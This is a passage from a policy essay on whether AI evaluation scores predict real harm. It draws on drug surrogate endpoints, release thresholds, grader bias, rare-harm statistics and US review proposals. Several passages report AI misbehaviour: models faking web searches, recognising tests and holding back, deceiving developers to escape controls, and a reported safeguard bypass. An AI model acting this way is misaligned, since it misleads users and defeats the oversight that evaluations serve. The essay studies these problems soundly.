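$\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, and $\Omega_{SY}$ is the covariance between the two effects. $A$ is the variance of the measured score gains, including noise, and $v$ is the variance in the outcome effect that remains once the score gain is known. For a 10 percent risk, $z$ is 1.28. Replacing $z$ with $-z$ gives the threshold for rejecting a change. The shipping threshold is the surrogate threshold effect, adapted to a single new product change.

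In the example, past changes raised the score by 0.5 points on average and the share of solved problems by 0.05 points. The company should ship a change only if it raises the score by at least 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5/0.465, or about 2.94 points, and should drop any change that lowers the score by 3.02 points or more. A gain of 2 points is too small to ship because, by the same formulas, it predicts a rise of about 0.19 points in the share of solved problems but leaves a 19 percent chance of no improvement.

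Under these thresholds, 14 percent of changes ship and 6 percent are rejected, so four-fifths still need a live test. Even with a true R-squared of 0.9, higher than for most of the cancer surrogates, the rule would decide only 43 percent of changes without a live test. A more precise evaluation also helps, since halving the noise in the score lowers the shipping threshold to 2.36 points.

The rule is less reliable when the company has to estimate the relationship from limited records. In Schultzberg's simulation with a 5 percent risk limit, 20 percent of companies with records of 100 past changes ended up with a rule that broke the limit, as did 13 percent of those with records of 200.

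### A grader that favours one version

More test questions reduce random noise, but they do not help if the automated grader treats the old and new versions differently. Suppose the share of correct replies rises from 63 percent in the old version to 65 percent in the new one. The grader wrongly passes 5 percent of incorrect replies from either version. It passes 90 percent of the old version's correct replies but only 87 percent of the new version's, because it handles the new version's style slightly worse. The measured pass rate then falls from about 58.6 to 58.3 percent, even though the new version gives more correct replies.

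| | Old version | New version, equally accurate grader | New version, less sensitive grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really correct | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Correct replies that pass | 56.70% | 58.50% | 56.55% |
| Incorrect replies that pass | 1.85% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Test score | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |

With an equally accurate grader, the real gain of 2.0 points appears as a gain of 1.7, which is too small but in the right direction. With the less sensitive grader, it appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and a larger test would only make the company more confident in that wrong answer.

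Such a bias is plausible because researchers have found that AI graders favour their own text. A company can look for it by asking people to label samples from both versions and checking whether the grader makes the same errors on each. Checking the grader only on the old version would miss the bias.

### Results from real experiments

Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Across 183 experiments, the R-squared was 0.023 after correction for noise. The fitted threshold for shipping a headline was a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent every headline to a live test.

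Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise does not explain the weak relationship. A better explanation is that the score measured clarity, while a vague headline can attract clicks by making readers curious. The experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt tests designed to measure the right outcome, but it does show that the method can rule out a score that would pass an ordinary precision check.

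A much larger test at Meta had better results. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) checked predictions against live results for a conversational assistant, using 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. Their basic score came from a model trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They combined it with three facts known before the experiment, including whether the new version used a more or less capable class of model than the old one. They then fixed the formula and applied it to later experiments.

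Across 113 of these later comparisons, the formula made 75 clear predictions. Live tests confirmed 58 of them, found no clear effect for the other 17, and never found an effect in the opposite direction. The basic score alone pointed the wrong way 31 times, all in comparisons between models of different capability. When both versions used the same class of model, the full formula did little better than the basic score. Much of the formula's success therefore came from including information about which model was more capable.

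So a relationship that holds for one kind of change may reverse for another. Mixing different kinds of change can also create a relationship where none exists. Schultzberg gives an example with two groups of changes, such as rewritten instructions and new models. Within each group, the score gain does not predict the outcome. But one group has higher gains in both score and outcome, so the combined data show an R-squared of 0.81. He recommends that companies define the kinds of change before they look at the relationship, and never combine them. Fleming gave a similar warning about the colon cancer trials.

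The records may also be selective. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes about ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at Nubank, a digital bank. Versions that failed fewer tests had more satisfied customers. The best versions reduced the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised a standard satisfaction measure by 37 points. But Nubank had used the test scores to exclude unpromising versions, so its data include few low-scoring versions that customers might have liked. Later versions also built on earlier ones, so scores and satisfaction could have risen together as the agent improved in other ways.

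Schultzberg shows that such filtering can make the relationship look stronger, even though one might expect the narrower range of scores to make it look weaker. In one of his examples, the company tested only changes with above-average scores. The usual correction for noise then subtracts more variation than the data contain, and a true R-squared of 0.6 is estimated as 1.

### How the evidence stops arriving

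Once a company ships changes on scores alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect users. It runs live tests only on changes with middling scores. If large gains in score stop helping users, the data it still collects may look almost the same as before.

Such a break could easily happen if developers start aiming for the score. Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period and accepts a 10 percent risk. From the seventh period on, very large improvements on the test began to make the outcome worse. The company shipped about 19 changes per period without a live test, and 31 percent of them failed to help or did harm. A statistical alarm based on the remaining live tests detected the break in only 1.7 percent of runs.

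The remedy is to audit some releases at random. The company ships the change as planned but keeps a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version so it can measure the effect. When the simulated company audited 40 percent of its releases, it detected the break in 96 percent of runs, usually within three or four periods. Over the rest of the simulation, the number of bad releases fell from 59 to 23. The releases must be chosen at random because if managers audited only the ones they were worried about, the results would not represent the ones they trusted.

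The FDA faces the same problem once it accepts a surrogate as validated. Its 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs worked somewhat like an audit, although it covered every new diabetes drug rather than a random sample.

### Predicting how often a model will misbehave

Engagement and customer satisfaction don't measure safety. The closest attempt to validate a safety test the way a surrogate is validated comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

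The comparison covered kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half. For forbidden content, the simulation correctly predicted 92 percent of the time whether the problem would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused problems before, was right 54 percent of the time, about as good as chance.

The simulation predicted exact rates less well. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others, so even a crude forecast would produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation also greatly underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.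 The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

This is stronger evidence than most safety tests have, because Williams and colleagues made predictions that later data could contradict. The method also reduces the problem of models recognising tests. A detector labelled nearly all conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Still, the study predicts how often a grader will flag a model's replies, not how many people come to harm. The same grader judged both the simulated and the real replies, so any misbehaviour it cannot detect would be missing from both sets of results.

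### Harms too rare to count

To apply trial-level surrogacy to catastrophes, researchers would need a test score for each of many past safeguards and the effect of each safeguard on the number of catastrophes. If all of those effects are zero, the outcome does not vary, so there is no relationship to estimate. The R-squared is undefined, and the formula for the shipping threshold would divide by zero.

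Even harms that do occur can be too rare for a trial to measure a safeguard's effect on them. Suppose a safeguard halves the rate of a serious harm from one in a million conversations to one in two million. By the standard formula, an A/B test would need about 47 million conversations in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A very large company might manage one such test, if it could find out which conversations led to harm. Trial-level surrogacy would require tests of dozens or hundreds of safeguards.

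The ship, test or kill rule also limits only the chance that a release does harm, not how much harm it does. A change with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster would pass a 10 percent limit. The rule may be acceptable when the worst result is a few more unresolved customer complaints, since the company can reverse the change.

Without outcomes, developers often rely on clean test results. Kaur calculates how many prompts they need before a clean result is unlikely to be luck. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, the chance that $n$ independent prompts reveal nothing is $0.999^n$. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, that chance is 59 percent, so the model would probably pass without a single failure. To reduce the chance below 5 percent, developers need

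$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

The number rises in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| Harmful answers | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Even one harmful answer in 100,000 is a high rate for a widely used model, because it adds up to 10,000 in every billion answers.

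These figures also hold only if the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on the same request. If 520 prompts came in groups of 25 variations, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, they would provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones. The calculation covers only the kind of prompt in the test. If real attackers write very different requests, even a million clean results would set no upper bound on how often they succeed. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

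Evaluators may be able to extrapolate from less extreme cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a seemingly harmless prompt may produce a harmful answer if someone tries it often enough. Researchers estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each of, for example, 1,000 prompts. They measure how much that probability rises from the worst 1 percent of prompts to the worst 0.1 percent, then extend the trend to the worst prompt in 100,000. The forecasts can depend heavily on the initial prompts, and an entirely new kind of attack might not follow the trend.

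Road safety researchers use similar statistics with more justification. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) estimates the number of crashes from near-collisions. It measures each near-collision by how many seconds remained before the vehicles would have hit each other, with zero meaning a crash. Near-collisions and crashes therefore lie on one scale, and researchers can compare their forecasts with police crash records. AI researchers have no comparable scale from a worrying answer to a catastrophe.

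### Near misses, misuse reports and human trials

If catastrophes are too rare to count, researchers could count an intermediate outcome that is closer to catastrophe than a test score is. That outcome would also be a surrogate, so they would still have to show that reducing it reduces catastrophic harm.

The idea of using near misses as a surrogate for disasters goes back to the 1930s, when Heinrich used insurance data to estimate that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* notes that critics have questioned the statistics and that a later version used quite different numbers. But even a constant ratio would not prove that preventing near misses prevents disasters, because the two may have different causes. For example, a filter could greatly reduce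 near misses by stopping thousands of curious users from getting dangerous instructions, without hindering the few determined attackers who might use them.

Nobody can yet validate an AI evaluation the way a surrogate is validated, because the data do not exist. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for recording near misses. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, goes somewhat further by also requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition.

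Reports of misuse and other incidents are more plentiful but hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls them severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to report. The increase could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it or that journalists pay more attention. These reports could serve as an outcome only if changes in their number reflected changes in actual misuse. But a company that improves its monitoring may find more misuse even while its safeguards are reducing it. The count also depends on whether people choose to report incidents, since Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of them.

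Controlled human trials avoid these problems because researchers decide who gets the AI and measure everyone the same way. But each trial answers a narrow question, and a result for students may not apply to trained chemists. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name the AI system, the outcome, the population and what people would otherwise use.

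Results can differ even between similar tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it on a test of practical virology problems. On another virology test, which asked for long answers, AI made no clear difference. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI helped novices grow cells faster and with fewer attempts, but did not help more of them finish the core set of tasks. So a benefit at one laboratory step did not predict a benefit across the whole sequence, and finishing the sequence is only a surrogate for carrying out an attack.

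Some researchers fill these gaps with expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides a cyberattack into steps and assigns a benchmark to each. For example, it uses an AI model's score on 40 real software flaws for the step in which attackers exploit a weakness in a company's software. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop in which experts estimated how an AI model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark translates into a probability in this kind of risk model. The paper's conclusion calls this a preliminary demonstration.

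Each assumption in such models is written down, so researchers can test some of them separately, as the laboratory trial did with experts' forecasts of novices' success. Other assumptions, such as how many capable people would attempt an attack, are much harder to test.

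## What would the drug record suggest for releasing AI systems on test scores?

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to prove that an AI model is safe before releasing it. But in 2026 the government began to review the most capable models, and members of Congress proposed letting it block dangerous ones. All of these schemes rely on tests, so it matters whether anyone has to show that the results predict real harm.

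### The White House arrangement

The current reviews stem from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

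The arrangement is formally voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But the government has acted without a developer's agreement. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after someone reportedly bypassed their safeguards, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks. The voluntary framework was not yet final, so the department must have used other powers, and a developer that declines a review has to take those powers into account. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

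The evidence in these reviews comes from a danger test. The order does not require anyone to show that a high score on the classified benchmark predicts cyberattacks, and it sets no score at which a release must stop. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner.

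Thirty days is enough to run benchmarks, but not to run an outcome study like the one Hong and colleagues did. Their novices worked in the laboratory for eight weeks, after months of preparation.

In September, six developers also signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan for independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December they agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

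### Three bills and Hinton's proposal

Congress has three main proposals before it, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test models | What a release would require |
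|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meeting safety standards set by the government |

The comparison lists no duty in any of the bills to show that test results predict harm. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), did at least define catastrophic risk, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition is precise enough to serve as an outcome, but such incidents are too rare for anyone to validate a test against them.

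Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). In a podcast on 6 October, he said that developers should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it. He compared this with new drugs and said that convincing the FDA costs around a billion dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). The idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators, according to another Chinese account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).

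Hinton's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the developer, but in the remarks IT之家 reported, he didn't specify a test or standard of evidence. The makers of encainide and flecainide also had the burden of proof, and they met it with recordings that showed fewer extra heartbeats.

The drug record suggests six rules for deciding what should count as proof. They work best for fairly common harms, and several don't work for catastrophes.

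### Name the harm and the setting

A developer should state which harm a score is a surrogate for, among which users, and with which safeguards switched on. HbA1c was a sound surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, but measuring it could not show that rosiglitazone caused heart failure.

For an AI model, the claim might be that a higher refusal rate means fewer novices will complete dangerous laboratory work with the help of the version hosted on the company's servers. That claim would not cover scams, advice to teenagers or downloaded copies without the safeguards. The White House's benchmark partly meets this rule because it covers only cyber abilities, but a low score on it is not evidence about biological weapons.

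Making such a claim costs little money. The main drawback is for marketing, because the developer could no longer present one good score as evidence that a model is safe in general.

Wide use outside the stated setting would defeat the rule. Many cardiologists gave antiarrhythmic drugs to patients without symptoms, although the FDA had not approved encainide and flecainide for such patients. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so most of its use could fall outside the stated setting. Developers could estimate this share from their own records, except for copies that run on other people's computers.

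### Grade the evidence for the link

The FDA at least has separate grades for surrogates that are reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit and surrogates that have been validated. Its mistake with amyloid was to change the grade between 2018 and 2021 without asking its outside advisers whether the new evidence justified the change. It also accepted dystrophin as a surrogate for eteplirsen, and then for three similar drugs, before any completed study had confirmed that eteplirsen helped patients.

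A regulator could grade AI tests in much the same way. The lowest grade would be for tests supported only by a plausible argument, which include most refusal benchmarks. A test could move up if a controlled study with people supported it, and reach the top grade if gains in the score had predicted gains in the outcome across many past changes. A company's customer-service test might qualify for the top grade, but only as a measure of solved problems. MedQA would stay in the lowest grade as a measure of how well patients use a chatbot's advice, because Bean and colleagues found little relationship between the two.

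It is less obvious who should pay for the studies. A good validation study also helps the developer's competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for another to run it. The Federation of American Scientists wants the NIH to pay for such work on drugs, and the same argument supports public funding for AI validation studies. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, so the billion dollars that Hinton mentioned would pay for about 500 trials of that size, far more than the available skilled staff could run.

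A grade can also go out of date, because developers may train their models towards a test or a new model may detect that it is being tested. The regulator would have to treat a grade as evidence about particular kinds of model and safeguard, and repeat some of the studies when the models or safeguards change.

### Start the outcome study before full release

Confirmatory trials of cancer drugs took about half as long when they were already running when the drug received accelerated approval. Starting a trial after approval is risky because few patients will join a trial of a drug they can already get, as happened with Makena.

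AI researchers at METR had the same problem in their second trial, which lost many developers who no longer wanted to work without AI. A company could avoid this by releasing a model in stages and choosing at random who gets it first. Everyone else would be the control group until they got access. The White House framework already includes an early stage in which only trusted partners have access. Those partners are not typical users, but a study of how they find and repair software flaws could begin at that stage.

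Testing a safeguard against a common harm takes a manageable number of conversations. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 ends with a user acting on dangerous medical advice, and a new safeguard is meant to halve that rate. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 47,000 conversations in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. They would also have to contact users to find out whether they acted on the advice. For a harm a thousand times rarer, researchers would need about 47 million conversations in each group.

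The developer would pay for the study and lose some early sales, and people in the later groups would wait longer for any benefits of the model. Staging is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights. Staging also offers little protection to people outside the study, such as the victim of a scam.

### Decide in advance which result reverses the decision

Before CAST enrolled patients, its safety board added a stopping boundary for harm, which its members did not expect to need. Biogen and Covis, by contrast, looked for explanations after their trials had produced disappointing results.

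An AI developer could make a similar commitment, such as withdrawing a medical feature if a study finds that its users choose unsafe care more often than the control group by a stated margin. The developer would also have to say what happens if the study is inconclusive. Under the FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs, for example, a company with too little data could not pass.

The FDA's standard for diabetes drugs would have changed how people read the laboratory trial of novices. The estimated ratio of success with AI to success without it was reassuringly below 1, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.62, well above the limit of 1.8 that the FDA set for a diabetes drug before approval. The trial had only nine successes, which was too little data to meet that standard.

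Developers sometimes act on bad results without any such rule. IT之家 reports that OpenAI shelved its newest model in the autumn of 2026, after tests raised concerns about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. But a company that decides case by case can also release a model despite bad results when a competitor is about to release something better. A commitment makes that harder only if it is public, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether the company has moved the limit.

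Under this rule, the developer would lose the product if the study went badly, and some bad results would be due to chance alone. Customers who depended on the model would lose it too.

### Let approval lapse if the study is late

The FDA has to act to remove a drug from the market, which took years with Makena. Congress has since simplified the procedure, but a drug still stays on sale until the agency completes it. Under a lapse rule, an AI model would come off the market on a fixed date unless the developer had finished the study.

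This would reverse the developer's incentive to delay. The hypothetical drug discussed earlier has an even chance of failing its trial, and each year of delay is worth about $100 million to the company under the present system. If approval had lapsed, the company would earn nothing until it had a result, and could expect an average of $100 million a year once it finished the trial.

Switching off a model on the company's own servers is technically easy, but it could disrupt a hospital or software firm that might have built its work around the model. The study could also be late for reasons beyond the developer's control. The regulator could limit the disruption by first closing the model to new customers, but each exception gives developers a reason to expect another.

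The rapid replacement of models is a bigger threat to the rule. Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial of novices was running, so a developer could retire a model shortly before its deadline and start again with the next version. To prevent this, the duty to finish the study would have to pass to any successor that relies on the same test score or safeguard. For open-weight models, a lapse would stop only official distribution.

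### Audit some decisions at random

Because rosiglitazone had regular approval, US law did not require its maker to check the surrogate against patients' health. Random audits of AI systems would keep providing some evidence of how well test scores match real-world results, even when everyone trusts the test, as audits did in Schultzberg's simulation.

A small group of users would have to stay on the older version for a while. The regulator would need its own staff to choose which releases to audit and to check the results, or developers might steer audits towards changes they expected to do well. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could do this job.

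Random audits can work for small updates because there are many of them, but there are too few major models. If one major release in ten does serious harm and the regulator audits four a year, the chance of catching at least one harmful release in a year would be only about 34 percent, even if every audit were accurate. It would make more sense to audit every major release.

### The case against approval before release

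Critics' first objection is that developers cannot prepare for a review whose criteria they have not seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish its framework. Drug companies make a similar complaint about accelerated approval, although they can look up which surrogates the FDA has accepted before.

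The government has good reason to keep some of the material secret, since developers could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. It could still publish what the test is meant to predict, how strong the evidence is and what happens after a bad result. Keeping those points secret doesn't protect anyone from a cyberattack, and it prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes. Conner also notes that it is unclear whether developers may still share models with other governments.

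The second objection is that reviews delay benefits. Most of the life-years gained from early access to cancer drugs came from a few exceptional treatments, and a stricter system might have delayed those too. A delay could also leave people less safe. Mythos worried officials because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks and hospitals, but defenders can use the same ability to find and repair them. When the Commerce Department intervened in June, legitimate users lost access to two models for more than two weeks.

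The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. A 30-day review is a short delay compared with the three years that accelerated approval saves. Requiring developers to finish a trial lasting more than a year before any release would be a far greater burden, and the model might be obsolete by the end. Staged release avoids much of that burden for ordinary harms. It doesn't help with an open-weight model, whose release the regulator must either allow or prevent.

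Approval may also protect large firms from competition. A company with many lawyers and testers can afford a review more easily than a start-up or a university group. Stan adds that the companies that had read the White House framework were the big ones, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If every developer had to spend anything like Hinton's billion dollars, few could enter the market. A capability threshold would spare most small developers, but only if they could find out what it is.

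The most serious objection is that the regulator might have no reliable basis for approving a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, writing that the framework's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods "that do not yet exist". If the government approved models on weak tests anyway, its approval would give those tests undeserved authority. Before CAST, cardiologists had FDA-approved drugs, a plausible theory and an excellent surrogate result, and many of them thought a placebo trial would be unethical.

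### The case for the power to withhold approval

Supporters of an AI regulator say companies will not produce good evidence until they need it. The AI Now Institute argues that drug companies produce evidence because the FDA can keep a product off the market. On this view, waiting for better AI tests before creating a regulator makes no sense, because developers have little reason to pay for those tests now.

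The diabetes drugs support this argument well. The outcome trials that followed the FDA's 2008 guidance revealed both harms and benefits that HbA1c had not shown. The long delays in confirmatory trials after accelerated approval also support it, because the FDA has the most influence over a company before it lets the company sell the drug.

But a regulator with approval power gets only the evidence it asks for. The FDA had this power in the 1980s and used it to obtain data on extra heartbeats. The trial that revealed the deaths was publicly funded, and no approval depended on it. Similarly, if an AI regulator asked for refusal rates, developers would supply very good ones. The MONITOR Act would therefore improve knowledge of real harm only if the regulator used its licensing power to demand outcome studies where possible.

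Making developers pay for harm could complement approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would give them a reason to look for harms outside the official tests. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The bill's main weakness is delay. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

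### Tests as warnings

A third view is that developers and governments should keep using unvalidated tests, but only as warnings. If a model writes working instructions for an attack during a test, it has that ability, whether or not past catastrophes are available to validate the test. A failure to write them is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

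To see how unequal the two results can be, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that a test flags 30 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the others.

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 30 | 70 |
| Other models | 90 | 810 |
| Share that are dangerous | 25% | 8% |

A warning raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 to 25 percent, which is a good reason to investigate further. A pass lowers it only from 10 to 8 percent. Because three-quarters of the warnings are false alarms, banning every flagged model would do a lot of damage, and requiring a closer look would do much less.

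This is the most defensible use of today's tests for rare and severe harms, but people tend to treat a pass as clearance. A company that has passed a government review will want to tell its customers, and few customers will ask how many dangerous models the test misses. Evaluators could discourage that mistake by reporting how long they searched, what access they had and which kinds of attack they left out.

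The White House arrangement has the same problem. A model that scores below the classified threshold is not a covered frontier model, so the government does not get its 30 days of access. If the first test underestimated the model, officials would have no further chance under the framework to find out.
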